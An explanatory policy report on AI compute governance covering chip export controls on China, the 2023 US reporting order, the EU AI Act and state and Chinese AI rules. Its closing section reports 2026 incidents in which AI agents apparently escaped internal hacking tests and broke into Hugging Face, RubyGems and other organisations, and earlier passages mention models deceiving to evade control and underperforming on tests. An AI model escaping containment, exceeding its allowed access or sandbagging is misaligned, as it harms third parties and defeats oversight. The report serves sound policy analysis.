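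DeepSeek's cluster also shows how hard the supercomputer limit is to apply. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argued that the cluster likely breached the limit, according to Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, at 67 teraflops per chip, its 2,048 H800s reach 137 petaflops, under the limit of 200. But the chips also have a faster mode that rounds 32-bit inputs to 19 bits before multiplying. In that mode the cluster would reach about 1,000 petaflops, and BIS's definition does not mention such formats.

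### Huawei's chips and the gap in computing power

Chinese companies that cannot get Nvidia's chips mostly turn to Huawei's Ascend AI chips. *Huawei Horinger* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, describes one of the largest Chinese sites, a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI estimates capacity from satellite pictures of buildings and cooling equipment. It puts the site at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100s, running on Ascend 910B and 910C chips and drawing 170 megawatts.

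That is 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, which summarises a report of 6 November 2026. Colossus 2 would then have the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100 equivalents in early 2028, but the largest site's capacity, by its records, has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If both trends hold, Horinger's capacity will fall to about 3 percent of the largest site's.

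These comparisons use peak speed on 8-bit numbers, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* warns that adding up operations per second leaves a lot out. Chinese chips probably do worse in practice than on paper. Epoch AI describes the software for them as unstable and badly documented, and expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training whenever they can get them.

Huawei's output is the other constraint. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data, and China makes little of it. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei and gets nearly three times as much computing out of each gigabyte. Together, these figures put Nvidia's output at roughly 200 times Huawei's. By 2028, Nvidia should have 11 times as much memory and get nine times as much computing out of each gigabyte,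 which would still put its output at about 100 times Huawei's.

The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, sees such numbers as evidence that the controls work. It argues that even if Huawei increased its output a hundredfold by 2027, it would still produce less than half as much as Nvidia, and that Chinese demand is growing so fast that the shortage will get worse. On this view, the restrictions on equipment and memory matter as much as those on finished chips, because they prevent China from replacing restricted chips with its own, as NUDT did with Matrix-2000. By the same reasoning, selling China large numbers of Nvidia's H200 chips, as Washington later allowed, would undo much of what the controls had achieved.

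The opposite reading is that the controls are creating the competitor they were meant to prevent. *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train them. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines. Chinese developers had little reason to put up with the bad software for domestic chips while they could buy Nvidia's chips. Now they have to fix that software, and every improvement makes the next American restriction less effective. BIS acknowledged in 2023 that its rules might give Chinese suppliers an opening.

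Both readings can be right, since the first is mostly about the next few years and the second about the next decade. There is strong evidence of a large gap in computing power today. It is less certain how much of that gap the controls caused, because American companies also spend far more on data centres. Some of Huawei's capacity also came from foreign rather than domestic production. Analysts who took Ascend chips apart found silicon from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. Huawei had obtained it through an intermediary until TSMC stopped the deliveries in 2024.

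Seven percent of the world's largest site is also still a great deal of computing. At 40 percent of peak speed on 16-bit numbers, 81,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 36 days:

10^26 ÷ (81,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4) ≈ 3.1 million seconds

Even if Huawei's chips achieved only half of that, the run would take less than three months. Chinese companies have fewer chips for experiments and serving customers, but a shortage on this scale does not rule out training a very large model.

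BIS said it wanted to slow down China's military, and none of these figures measure that. If Beijing can direct private companies as easily as the distinguishability argument assumes, it can also give the armed forces priority for scarce chips, so the shortage will mostly affect online shops, carmakers and start-ups. The controls would still hurt the military if its most valuable systems depended on frontier models from those companies, but they would do much less to hinder a weapons programme that needs a few thousand chips and has priority for them.

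## 2023 to January 2025: reporting on frontier models in the United States

Export controls on chips could slow a foreign developer, but in 2023 the most capable models came from American companies, which could buy as many chips as they could afford. President Biden addressed those companies in *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), which he signed on 30 October. Part of the order concerned "dual-use foundation models". These are general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that are good at dangerous tasks, or that someone could easily modify to be good at them. The order gave three examples of such tasks:

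- helping people without expertise to make, obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, against a wide range of targets
- evading human control through deception

A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against these uses.

In the earlier cases, officials distrusted the buyer. Here, the harm might come from a customer with an account, a thief with a copy of the weights or, in the third example, the model itself. Nobody accused the developers of wanting to cause harm, but only a few companies could build such a capable model, and most of them were subject to American law.

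### Why the order asked for reports

The government did not want to stop these companies. The order called for addressing AI's risks "without unduly reducing its benefits" and for policies that would let the United States lead in the field. A ban on training large models would have blocked useful models as well as dangerous ones.

Officials also didn't know whether any model could do these things. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler wrote in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that the first paper on testing models for dangerous capabilities was only about a year old. The developers had the best evidence, so it made sense to ask them first. But a duty to report could not have stopped Meta from publishing the weights of its largest Llama 3 model in July 2024 for anyone to download.

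The president's legal powers were another reason. Congress had passed no law on licensing AI models, so the order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for war production. The act lets the government require companies to file reports, open their records and testify under oath, partly to study how well American industry supports national defence. It gives the government no obvious way to forbid a company from training a model on the grounds that the model might be dangerous.

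This legal basis affected how BIS described the problem. Most of the reasons it gave for its proposed reporting rule, published in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September, concern military supply. BIS wrote that arms makers use AI in aircraft, tanks and missile launchers, so the government needs to know whether enough companies are building advanced models and whether the models are reliable and secure enough for defence products. Only at the end does BIS mention the danger that foreign adversaries or non-state groups might use a model to develop weapons. The president had worried that highly capable models would be misused, while BIS was mostly concerned that the defence industry might not get good ones. The questions for companies were nearly the same in both cases, which supports the view that agencies describe a threat in terms that fit their powers.

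### What companies had to report

The order told the Commerce Department to decide which models and computing clusters the duty covered, and to update its decision regularly. Until then, three limits applied:

| What the duty covered | Limit | What the company had to report |
|---|---|---|
| Any model | More than 10^26 operations in training | Training plans, security, who holds the weights, results of safety tests |
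| Model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA | More than 10^23 operations in training | The same |
| Computing cluster in one data centre, with links faster than 100 gigabits per second | 10^20 operations per second for AI training | Existence, location and total computing power |

A cluster at the limit is equivalent to about 100,000 Nvidia H100s.

The safety tests were mainly "red-teaming", in which testers try to find a system's flaws and get it to do harmful things. Until NIST published guidance on such tests, companies had to report any results on biological weapons, software flaws, attempts to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself. The order did not require companies to run the tests, but Heim and Koessler thought the duty to report would push them to do so to avoid looking irresponsible.

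Under a separate provision, the Commerce Department was to propose a rule requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a model that might be useful for cyberattacks. The interim test for such a model was again 10^26 operations, on a cluster above the limit.

BIS sent a mandatory survey to the developers it had identified on 26 January 2024. Its September proposal would have required reports every quarter. A notice due on 15 April, for example, would cover everything the company planned up to 15 October. BIS would then send detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A company with nothing more to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies were above the limits and that reporting would take a total of 5,000 hours a year. For 15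 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or two months of one employee's time.

BIS also proposed dropping the requirement that a cluster be in a single data centre, so a company could not avoid the duty by splitting a cluster between two connected sites. It would also expand the definition of training to include later stages such as fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model further on a smaller set of data.

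BIS had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. He did so through section 2(ggg) of Executive Order 14148, according to the legal database Counsel Stack. A further order, published in the Federal Register at the end of the month, required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. The duty to report had lasted about a year. Because the law keeps such reports confidential, outsiders can't tell what the government learned from them.

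### How far a model of 2024 stood from the limit

The rule of thumb for training compute, six operations per parameter per token, comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). When a model processes a token, each parameter takes part in two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many, or four more.

The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on slightly more than 15 trillion tokens:

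6 × 4.05 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 ≈ 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta's paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), gives a training budget of 3.8 × 10^25 operations, so the estimate is off by about 4 percent. Meta would have needed to train a model of the same size on about 41 trillion tokens to reach the limit.

The table compares this model with earlier and later ones. The figures for GPT-3 and Google's PaLM come from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). The figure for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 is an estimate by Epoch AI, which labels it speculative.

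| Model | Year | Training compute, FLOP | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 0.3 percent |
| PaLM | 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 2.5 percent |
| Llama 3 405B | 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 38 percent |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 150 percent |

BIS acknowledged in September 2024 that the limit was above "all or virtually all models in use". Epoch AI estimates that the first model to pass it was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, a few weeks after the order was revoked. The duty probably still applied to Grok-3 during its development, because it covered planned and ongoing training and xAI probably did most of the work while the order was in force.

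### The argument over compute as a measure of danger

Researchers disagree about such thresholds. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) describes a "clear lack of consensus" and names Heim and Koessler on one side and Sara Hooker on the other.

Heim and Koessler defend training compute as a first filter, although they call it a "very crude proxy" for risk. More compute tends to make a model better at predicting its data, which tends to make it more capable, and more capable models tend to pose more risk. None of these links is reliable. The case for compute is mostly that other measures are worse at warning officials before anyone has trained a dangerous model. A developer knows roughly how large a training run will be before it starts, because it has to plan for the chips and the money. A cloud company can confirm the figure without seeing the model or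 the data. Capability tests reveal more about danger, but nobody can run them until the model exists, and a developer can make a model do badly on them on purpose.

Heim and Koessler add that a crude measure such as training compute should trigger only light duties, such as notifying the government and testing the model, and that any more demanding ones should depend on the test results. The duties would also fall on companies that can afford them, since 10^26 operations cost about $70 million in chip rental alone, even at the optimistic prices Heim and Koessler assumed.

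*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) calls the existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Hooker headed the research arm of Cohere, an AI developer, at the time, and Cohere adapted the essay into advice for policymakers in *The Limits of Thresholds*. The company had an interest in the outcome, though a threshold as high as 10^26 operations would probably not have covered its models.

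Hooker complains that no government has explained why it chose its number. That is fair, since the order gives no reason for 10^26 or 10^23. The biological limit of 10^23 looks especially arbitrary. The protein model xTrimoPGLM, from the Chinese company BioMap and Tsinghua University, took about six times that much compute, and Hooker sees no sign that models of this size are more dangerous than earlier ones. A developer could also avoid the biological limit by keeping biological data below half of the training data. Heim and Koessler were themselves unsure about this limit, because researchers know little about how compute relates to capability in biology.

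Hooker's main evidence is that small models keep overtaking large ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B easily beats Falcon 180B, an older model with 22 times as many parameters. On one public leaderboard, the best scores for models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 to 77 percent in two years. But the thresholds are set in operations, and training a small model on enough text can take many operations. Llama 3 8B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon 180B on 3.5 trillion, so the rule of thumb gives 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP for the first and 3.8 × 10^24 for the second. The smaller model took about a fifth of the compute, a much narrower gap than the one in size. The comparison still supports Hooker's case, since a threshold between the two figures would have covered the weaker model and missed the better one.

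A more serious objection is that training compute doesn't account for improvements made after training. A developer can let a model reason at length, have it produce many answers and pick the best, or give it a search engine or a book of specialist text. Hooker cites estimates that such techniques can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. Heim and Koessler accept these estimates but expect that the gains will not let a model "leapfrog" others trained with orders of magnitude more compute, partly because some of the techniques work better on larger models.

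Hooker also found the rules vague about how to count computing power. In a "mixture of experts" model, each token passes through only some of the parameters. *UberWeb* (2026) lists one such model, Trinity Large, with 400 billion parameters in total, 13 billion active for each token and 17 trillion tokens of training data. Counting only active parameters gives 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and counting all of them gives 4.1 × 10^25, about 30 times as much. Hooker would count every expert because they all contribute to the result. But the order refers to the computing power used in training, which suggests counting only active parameters, since inactive ones use almost none.

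Hooker suggests instead a threshold that selects a top percentage of each year's models, ranked by an index of several measures. This threshold would not go out of date, but it would select some models every year, even if all of them were harmless. An index that includes performance also cannot be calculated until a model is finished, so officials would lose the early warning that makes compute an attractive measure.

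Much of the disagreement depends on what a threshold triggers. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that a rule against deploying certain models would require carefully weighing costs and benefits, whereas a duty to register large models imposes little burden and gives the government much more information than it would otherwise have. The 2023 order created a duty of the second kind. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold would have faced some weeks of paperwork, so false alarms matter little. Dangerous models below the threshold are the more serious problem, and they become more likely as training gets cheaper and as models gain more from computing at the time of use.

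### Cheaper training

Researchers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with fewer operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls this the most widely discussed structural threat to rules based on compute. Suppose, for illustration, that the compute needed for a given performance falls by a factor of three each year. A model that would have taken 10^26 FLOP in October 2023 would then take, in October 2026,

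10^26 ÷ 3^3 ≈ 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP,

which is close to what DeepSeek used to train V3 in 2024. A limit still at 10^26 would miss that model by a factor of 27.

The real rate is uncertain, but some actual models suggest the same trend. On the day Trump revoked the order, DeepSeek released R1, which it had built on V3. Epoch AI's *2025 impact report* (2026) describes R1 as closing the gap with leading American models that were only months older. Gupta and Reddie mention another state-of-the-art Chinese model, Hunyuan-Large, whose developer also used chips that American export controls allowed.

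Someone with bad intentions may not need to train a model from scratch. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the original compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, so a person who starts from published weights can stay far below the limit. A developer can also use distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's answers. The smaller model gains much of the larger one's ability with far less compute.

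More and more models also pass the limit. Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gave a median forecast of 81 models above 10^26 by the end of 2028, and 165 above 10^25, the limit in the European Union's AI Act. Regular updates by Commerce would have helped with only one of these problems at a time. If officials lowered the limit because capable models needed less compute to train, they would have far more reports to read. Raising it to keep the number of reports manageable would mean missing more of the capable models.

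Training methods that need less compute weaken the limit less as an early warning. The companies with the most compute can use these methods too, so new capabilities will probably still appear first in very large models, which their developers would have to report. But the non-expert in the order's first example could use any model that is capable enough, not just the newest, and each year more of those models will fall below a fixed limit.

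### More computing at the time of use

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first widely used "reasoning models", which write out a long series of intermediate steps before answering. More steps take more computing and often give a better answer, without any change to the weights. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this extra computing could make a model below a training threshold as powerful as those above it. The paper also predicts that the gains will level off. A model of GPT-4's level, for example, might not be able to make good use of most of a 100,000-fold increase in computing per answer.

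Epoch AI measures overall progress with a capabilities index. Since the first reasoning models appeared, the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason, so reasoning seems to account for more than half of recent progress among the best models. Some of that progress comes from training models to reason, which BIS's proposed definition of training would have included, and the rest comes from computing at the time of use.

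R1 tests Heim and Koessler's prediction more directly. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics contest for American school students, R1 scored about 80 percent. GPT-4.5, a model without this kind of reasoning that OpenAI released five weeks later, scored about 37 percent. Epoch AI puts GPT-4.5's training compute in the same class as Grok-3's, which would be at least roughly 30 times V3's. A much smaller training run had therefore produced a model that was better at mathematics. Heim and Koessler were more accurate about which companies would lead. In the months after R1, the top scores on Epoch AI's index came from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which have far more compute than DeepSeek and had added reasoning to their own models.

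A regulator could try to repair the threshold by adding the computing that a model does in use, but the amounts are too small to matter. R1 uses about 37 billion parameters for each token, so a long answer of 20,000 tokens takes

2 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 2 × 10^4 ≈ 1.5 × 10^15 FLOP.

It would take more than two billion such answers to use as much compute as training V3 did, so one answer that helped somebody make a weapon would make no visible difference to the total. Another difficulty, according to *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, is that the threshold would then depend partly on how people use a model. A developer can report the size of a training run in advance, but it can't know how much compute its customers will later spend on a question, and once it has published the weights it may never find out.

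## 2023 to 2026: three lawmakers, three different fears

When President Trump revoked the federal duty to report in January 2025, the European Union had already written a similar duty into law. California, New York and Illinois passed their own versions over the next eighteen months, and China had been regulating public chatbots since August 2023. These laws cover many of the same models, but the lawmakers feared different dangers. The EU worried about harm that could spread across its market because so many companies build on the same few models, while the American states worried about a single catastrophe. China was concerned with what a chatbot might tell the public and what people might do as a result.

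As at BIS, each fear matches the powers of the body that acted on it. The EU passed its AI Act in 2024 mostly under its power to regulate the internal market. An American state can protect public safety but has little say over exports or defence. China's leading AI regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, supervises online content. But the fears also overlap. For example, the EU's detailed guidance to developers covers biological weapons and loss of control over a model.

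### The European Union: harm that spreads through a market

The AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact can come from a model's reach or from its foreseeable effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread from the developer to the companies that build products on the model, and then to their customers. For example, a flaw in a model used by thousands of banks and hospitals could harm the customers and patients of all of them at once, whereas a faulty loan program at one bank harms only that bank's customers.

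Nobody can measure a model's reach before its release, so the Act starts with training compute. Under *Article 51* (European Commission), a model carries systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. That is a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's order, and Meta's largest Llama 3 model falls between the two. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the European threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models, which only a handful of companies were developing at the time.

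Compute creates only a presumption, which a developer can contest by arguing that its model is less capable than the figure suggests. The Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model below the limit, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The panel needs a simple majority to issue an alert, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. An annex to the Act lists the criteria for designation: the number of parameters, the quality and size of the training data, the compute, the kinds of input and output, the results of capability tests, and the number of users. The Act presumes a high impact on the market once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. DeepSeek's V3, which was trained with about a third of 10^25 FLOP, could therefore still come under the rules if enough European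 companies used it.

The duties come in two tiers. The lower tier covers any model that can generate language and took more than 10^23 FLOP to train. The European Commission set this threshold in its guidelines, and GPT-3 would have passed it in 2020. Developers of such models must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, with some exemptions for open models. The upper tier covers models that carry systemic risk. Their developers must also test the models, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against theft, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

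A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets out how developers can comply with the Act. A developer that signs gives the AI Office a report on a model's risks and safeguards by the time it releases the model. A company that does not sign has to show the Commission another adequate way to comply, according to the text of the Act in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*.

The Commission's guidelines, also from July 2025, deal with some ways around a compute threshold. Technology's Legal Edge (2025), a law firm's blog, explains that a developer who distils a smaller model from a larger one must also count the larger model's training compute, so a small model is not exempt just because its last training step used little compute. A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original compute. Ordinary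 fine-tuning uses less than 1 percent, so someone who strips the safeguards from published weights usually has no duties as a developer.

The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now order corrective measures and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

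The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, describes how officials may examine a model. They can demand the weights, the source code and the same access as the developer's own employees. They can also make the developer switch off any logging that would reveal what they are testing, so that the company cannot prepare the model for the tests. In urgent cases, the Commission can block a model from the market before opening formal proceedings. BIS had no comparable powers under Biden's order.

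It is doubtful how much of this the AI Office can do. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect.

### California, New York and Illinois: a single catastrophe

In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. A year later he signed SB 53, a less strict law that mostly requires disclosure and took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027.

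Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, summarise the harm that the California and New York laws aim to prevent. A catastrophic risk is one that could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than one billion dollars in damage. In SB 53 the harm must arise from a single incident, and the model must contribute to it in one of three ways:

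- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a serious crime if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The words "single incident" exclude a lot. If criminals use a model to defraud a million people of $2,000 each, the damage is $2 billion, but it probably comes from a million separate incidents. The EU's definition, which emphasizes harm that spreads, fits that case much better.

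SB 53 defines a "frontier developer" as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. A "large" frontier developer also had, with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. Smaller ones only have to publish basic information about each new model and report incidents.

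The revenue test has little to do with danger. A start-up could spend a billion dollars of investors' money on a training run, sell almost nothing, and still have the lighter duties. Lawmakers evidently wanted to spare companies that could not afford the paperwork, but a company that can pay for 10^26 operations can usually afford to write a safety framework. New York uses the same $500 million figure, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

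The newer laws set stricter deadlines for reporting an incident. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) gives the deadlines as 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. California shortens its deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The deadlines apply only to a "critical safety incident", and most kinds listed in SB 53 involve death, injury or an actual catastrophe. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Fischer and Presta write that the New York and Illinois laws use essentially the same definition, and that no known escape by an AI agent has clearly met it.

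All three laws rely heavily on what developers write about themselves. Illinois goes furthest towards checking it. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it will be the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor can find out whether a company did the tests it promised. But since each company writes its own framework, a favourable audit would not show that the promises were strict enough.

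### China: public opinion and social stability

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on 15 August 2023. They cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that incites subversion, harms the country's image or undermines social stability. The measures also prohibit discrimination, pornography and privacy violations, as many countries' laws do.

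A provider has extra duties if its service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities", meaning it could influence what people think or move them to act together, as almost any public chatbot could. The provider must assess the service's security and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, regulators have turned this filing into an approval process for large models. The developer tests the model and sends the results to the provincial cyberspace office, which tries out the service itself and passes the file to Beijing. The service can open to the public once the filing is complete.

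*Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, a technical document from February 2024, lists 31 risks in five groups, with violations of socialist values first. The developer must have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks, and test the model on 1,000 questions drawn from it at random. At least 90 percent of the model's answers must be acceptable.

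Two further tests measure how often the model refuses to answer. The developer writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of them. It must also refuse no more than 5 percent of another 500 questions, which touch on subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups but have acceptable answers. Without the second test, a developer could pass the first with a chatbot that refused to discuss politics at all.

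The document also bars developers from training on a source if more than 5 percent of the material in a sample from it is illegal or harmful. Providers must keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords for filtering.

The filing requirement does not depend on compute. A small model on one server needs a filing if the public can chat with it, while a company can use the largest model in the country internally without one. This fits the threat model, because a chatbot can be persuasive or subversive without being large, but it needs an audience. The feared actor has no substitute for access to the Chinese public, and the Chinese government can cut off that access through app stores and internet providers.

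China therefore has far more filed services than the EU has models under its systemic-risk rules. The Cyberspace Administration counted 346 filed services by the end of March 2025. One of the first filings, in August 2023, came from SenseTime, which the United States had listed four years earlier for its role in surveillance in Xinjiang.

China has since added to the scheme without changing its purpose much. Apps that only call a model someone else has filed go through a simpler registration. Since September 2025, providers have had to label AI-generated content. In November 2025, a national standard took over the tests from the 2024 document. A draft from December 2025 covered chatbots that imitate human personalities and form emotional ties with users. It based the threshold for a security assessment directly on audience size, proposing one once a service had a million registered users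 or 100,000 monthly active users.

Chinese officials have also begun to discuss dangers closer to those in the American laws. In September 2025, a national standards committee published a safety framework that mentions loss of control and the misuse of AI to make weapons. But the framework is voluntary, so a developer who ignores it can still complete a filing.

### One model under all three sets of law

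Imagine a company with $2 billion in revenue that offers the same chatbot in Paris, San Francisco and Shanghai. American developers do not offer their chatbots in China, so the example is artificial, but it shows what each authority would learn. The model has 500 billion parameters and learns from 40 trillion tokens:

6 × 5 × 10^11 × 4 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

If training takes 60 days at a steady rate, the model passes the EU's limit on day 5 and California's on day 50. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass the EU's limit, and it knows this when it plans the run.

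| Event | EU AI Office | California | China's cyberspace regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company plans and starts training | Notice that the model will exceed 10^25 FLOP | Nothing about this model | Nothing |
| Employees use the finished model internally | Nothing routine, though officials can ask | Summary of catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months | Nothing |
| The company opens the chatbot to the public | Report on risks and safeguards, by the launch date | Published report, by the launch date | Test results, keywords and data sources, before the launch |
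| The chatbot criticises the Communist Party | Nothing | Nothing | Report, once the company has stopped the output and begun to correct the model |
| A user makes a pathogen with the model's help and kills 60 people | Report, within 10 days under the code | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if more people are in imminent danger | Report of illegal use |

EU regulators would learn about the model first, months before California officials, even if the company trained it in California. At first they would know little more than its size. Chinese regulators would learn nothing until the company wanted to launch. They would then learn in detail how the chatbot answers political questions, but not necessarily whether it could help someone make a pathogen.

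Of the three, only California routinely receives information about how developers use their models internally. This matters because companies now use their best models internally before releasing them, often to write code and do research. But the information comes in summaries from the developers and covers only catastrophic risks.

### Harm during a developer's own tests

In 2026 AI agents repeatedly caused harm before any customer was involved. The best-known case became public on 16 July, when Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, disclosed a breach carried out entirely by an autonomous agent. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, write that OpenAI identified the agents responsible five days later. They were built on GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model, and had escaped from an internal test of hacking skills. Anthropic then disclosed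 that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In September Google reported that a Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems after guessing passwords that it took to be part of the exercise.

An earlier case shows how much a reporting duty depends on the company. In May, OpenAI agents targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software. The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026) reports that the registry suspended new accounts for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files. OpenAI said its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and to gather public information, and that it could not confirm claims that they had tried to exploit security flaws. Independent researchers made the incident public in September. OpenAI had reported the attack on Hugging Face, but a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv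 that it had filed no formal report about the RubyGems incident (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*).

Each set of laws has a different gap here. SB 53 covers risks from a model's development, internal use and release, so testing is within its scope. But a hack that injures nobody will rarely count as a critical safety incident. China's measures would not apply, because they exclude companies and research institutes that develop generative AI without offering it to the public, though other Chinese laws, such as those on hacking and cybersecurity incidents, might. The AI Act sets a lower threshold for harm than SB 53, but it is unclear whether it applies to a model that is not yet on the market.

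The dispute is about an exemption for "research, testing and development" of systems and models before they reach the market. The exemption does not cover real-world testing. MLex (2026) notes that it is unclear how this applies when a model escapes from a test environment that its developer thought was closed.

OpenAI and Anthropic have some good arguments for relying on the exemption. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, told Soares (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026) that the Act is product legislation, built around concepts such as placing something on the market. On that reading, an internal research model is not yet a product. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that the duties for models with systemic risk begin when a developer places the model on the market, and that OpenAI said it had never released the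 model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. An escape also doesn't clearly count as "testing in the real world", which the Act defines as something a developer does on purpose, outside the laboratory, to gather data.

The Commission reads the law more broadly. It told Soares that the duties apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. This reading makes practical sense, because a developer who deliberately tests an agent on outside systems loses the exemption, and it would be odd if a developer whose containment failed could keep it. The Commission also has a simpler argument in the Hugging Face case if GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the European market, because OpenAI then had duties for at least one of the models involved. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

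The exemption may also protect the wrong people. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that academics can become liable under the Act when they publish code or models alongside their papers, as they routinely do. A university group could therefore have legal duties for sharing a harmless model, while a company that kept a dangerous model private could avoid them.

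Even if the Act applies, OpenAI may not have had to report the Hugging Face attack. Under the definition quoted by DLA Piper (2025), a serious incident must involve death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. Fischer and Presta think this definition arguably excludes the attack. They add that the Commission counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but only in non-binding guidance. The code of practice sets a five-day deadline for reporting such breaches. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude that the attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

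The Commission has moved slowly towards a decision. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). In *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, Constantin (2026) reports that the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, described the first requests under the Act in October. The Commission asked about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. It also asked whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, and whether the breaches had affected any organisations in the EU.

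On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. The investigations could open that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission could ask questions without settling the dispute over the exemption, but it would probably have to settle it before imposing a fine. The companies could then take the matter to the EU's courts.

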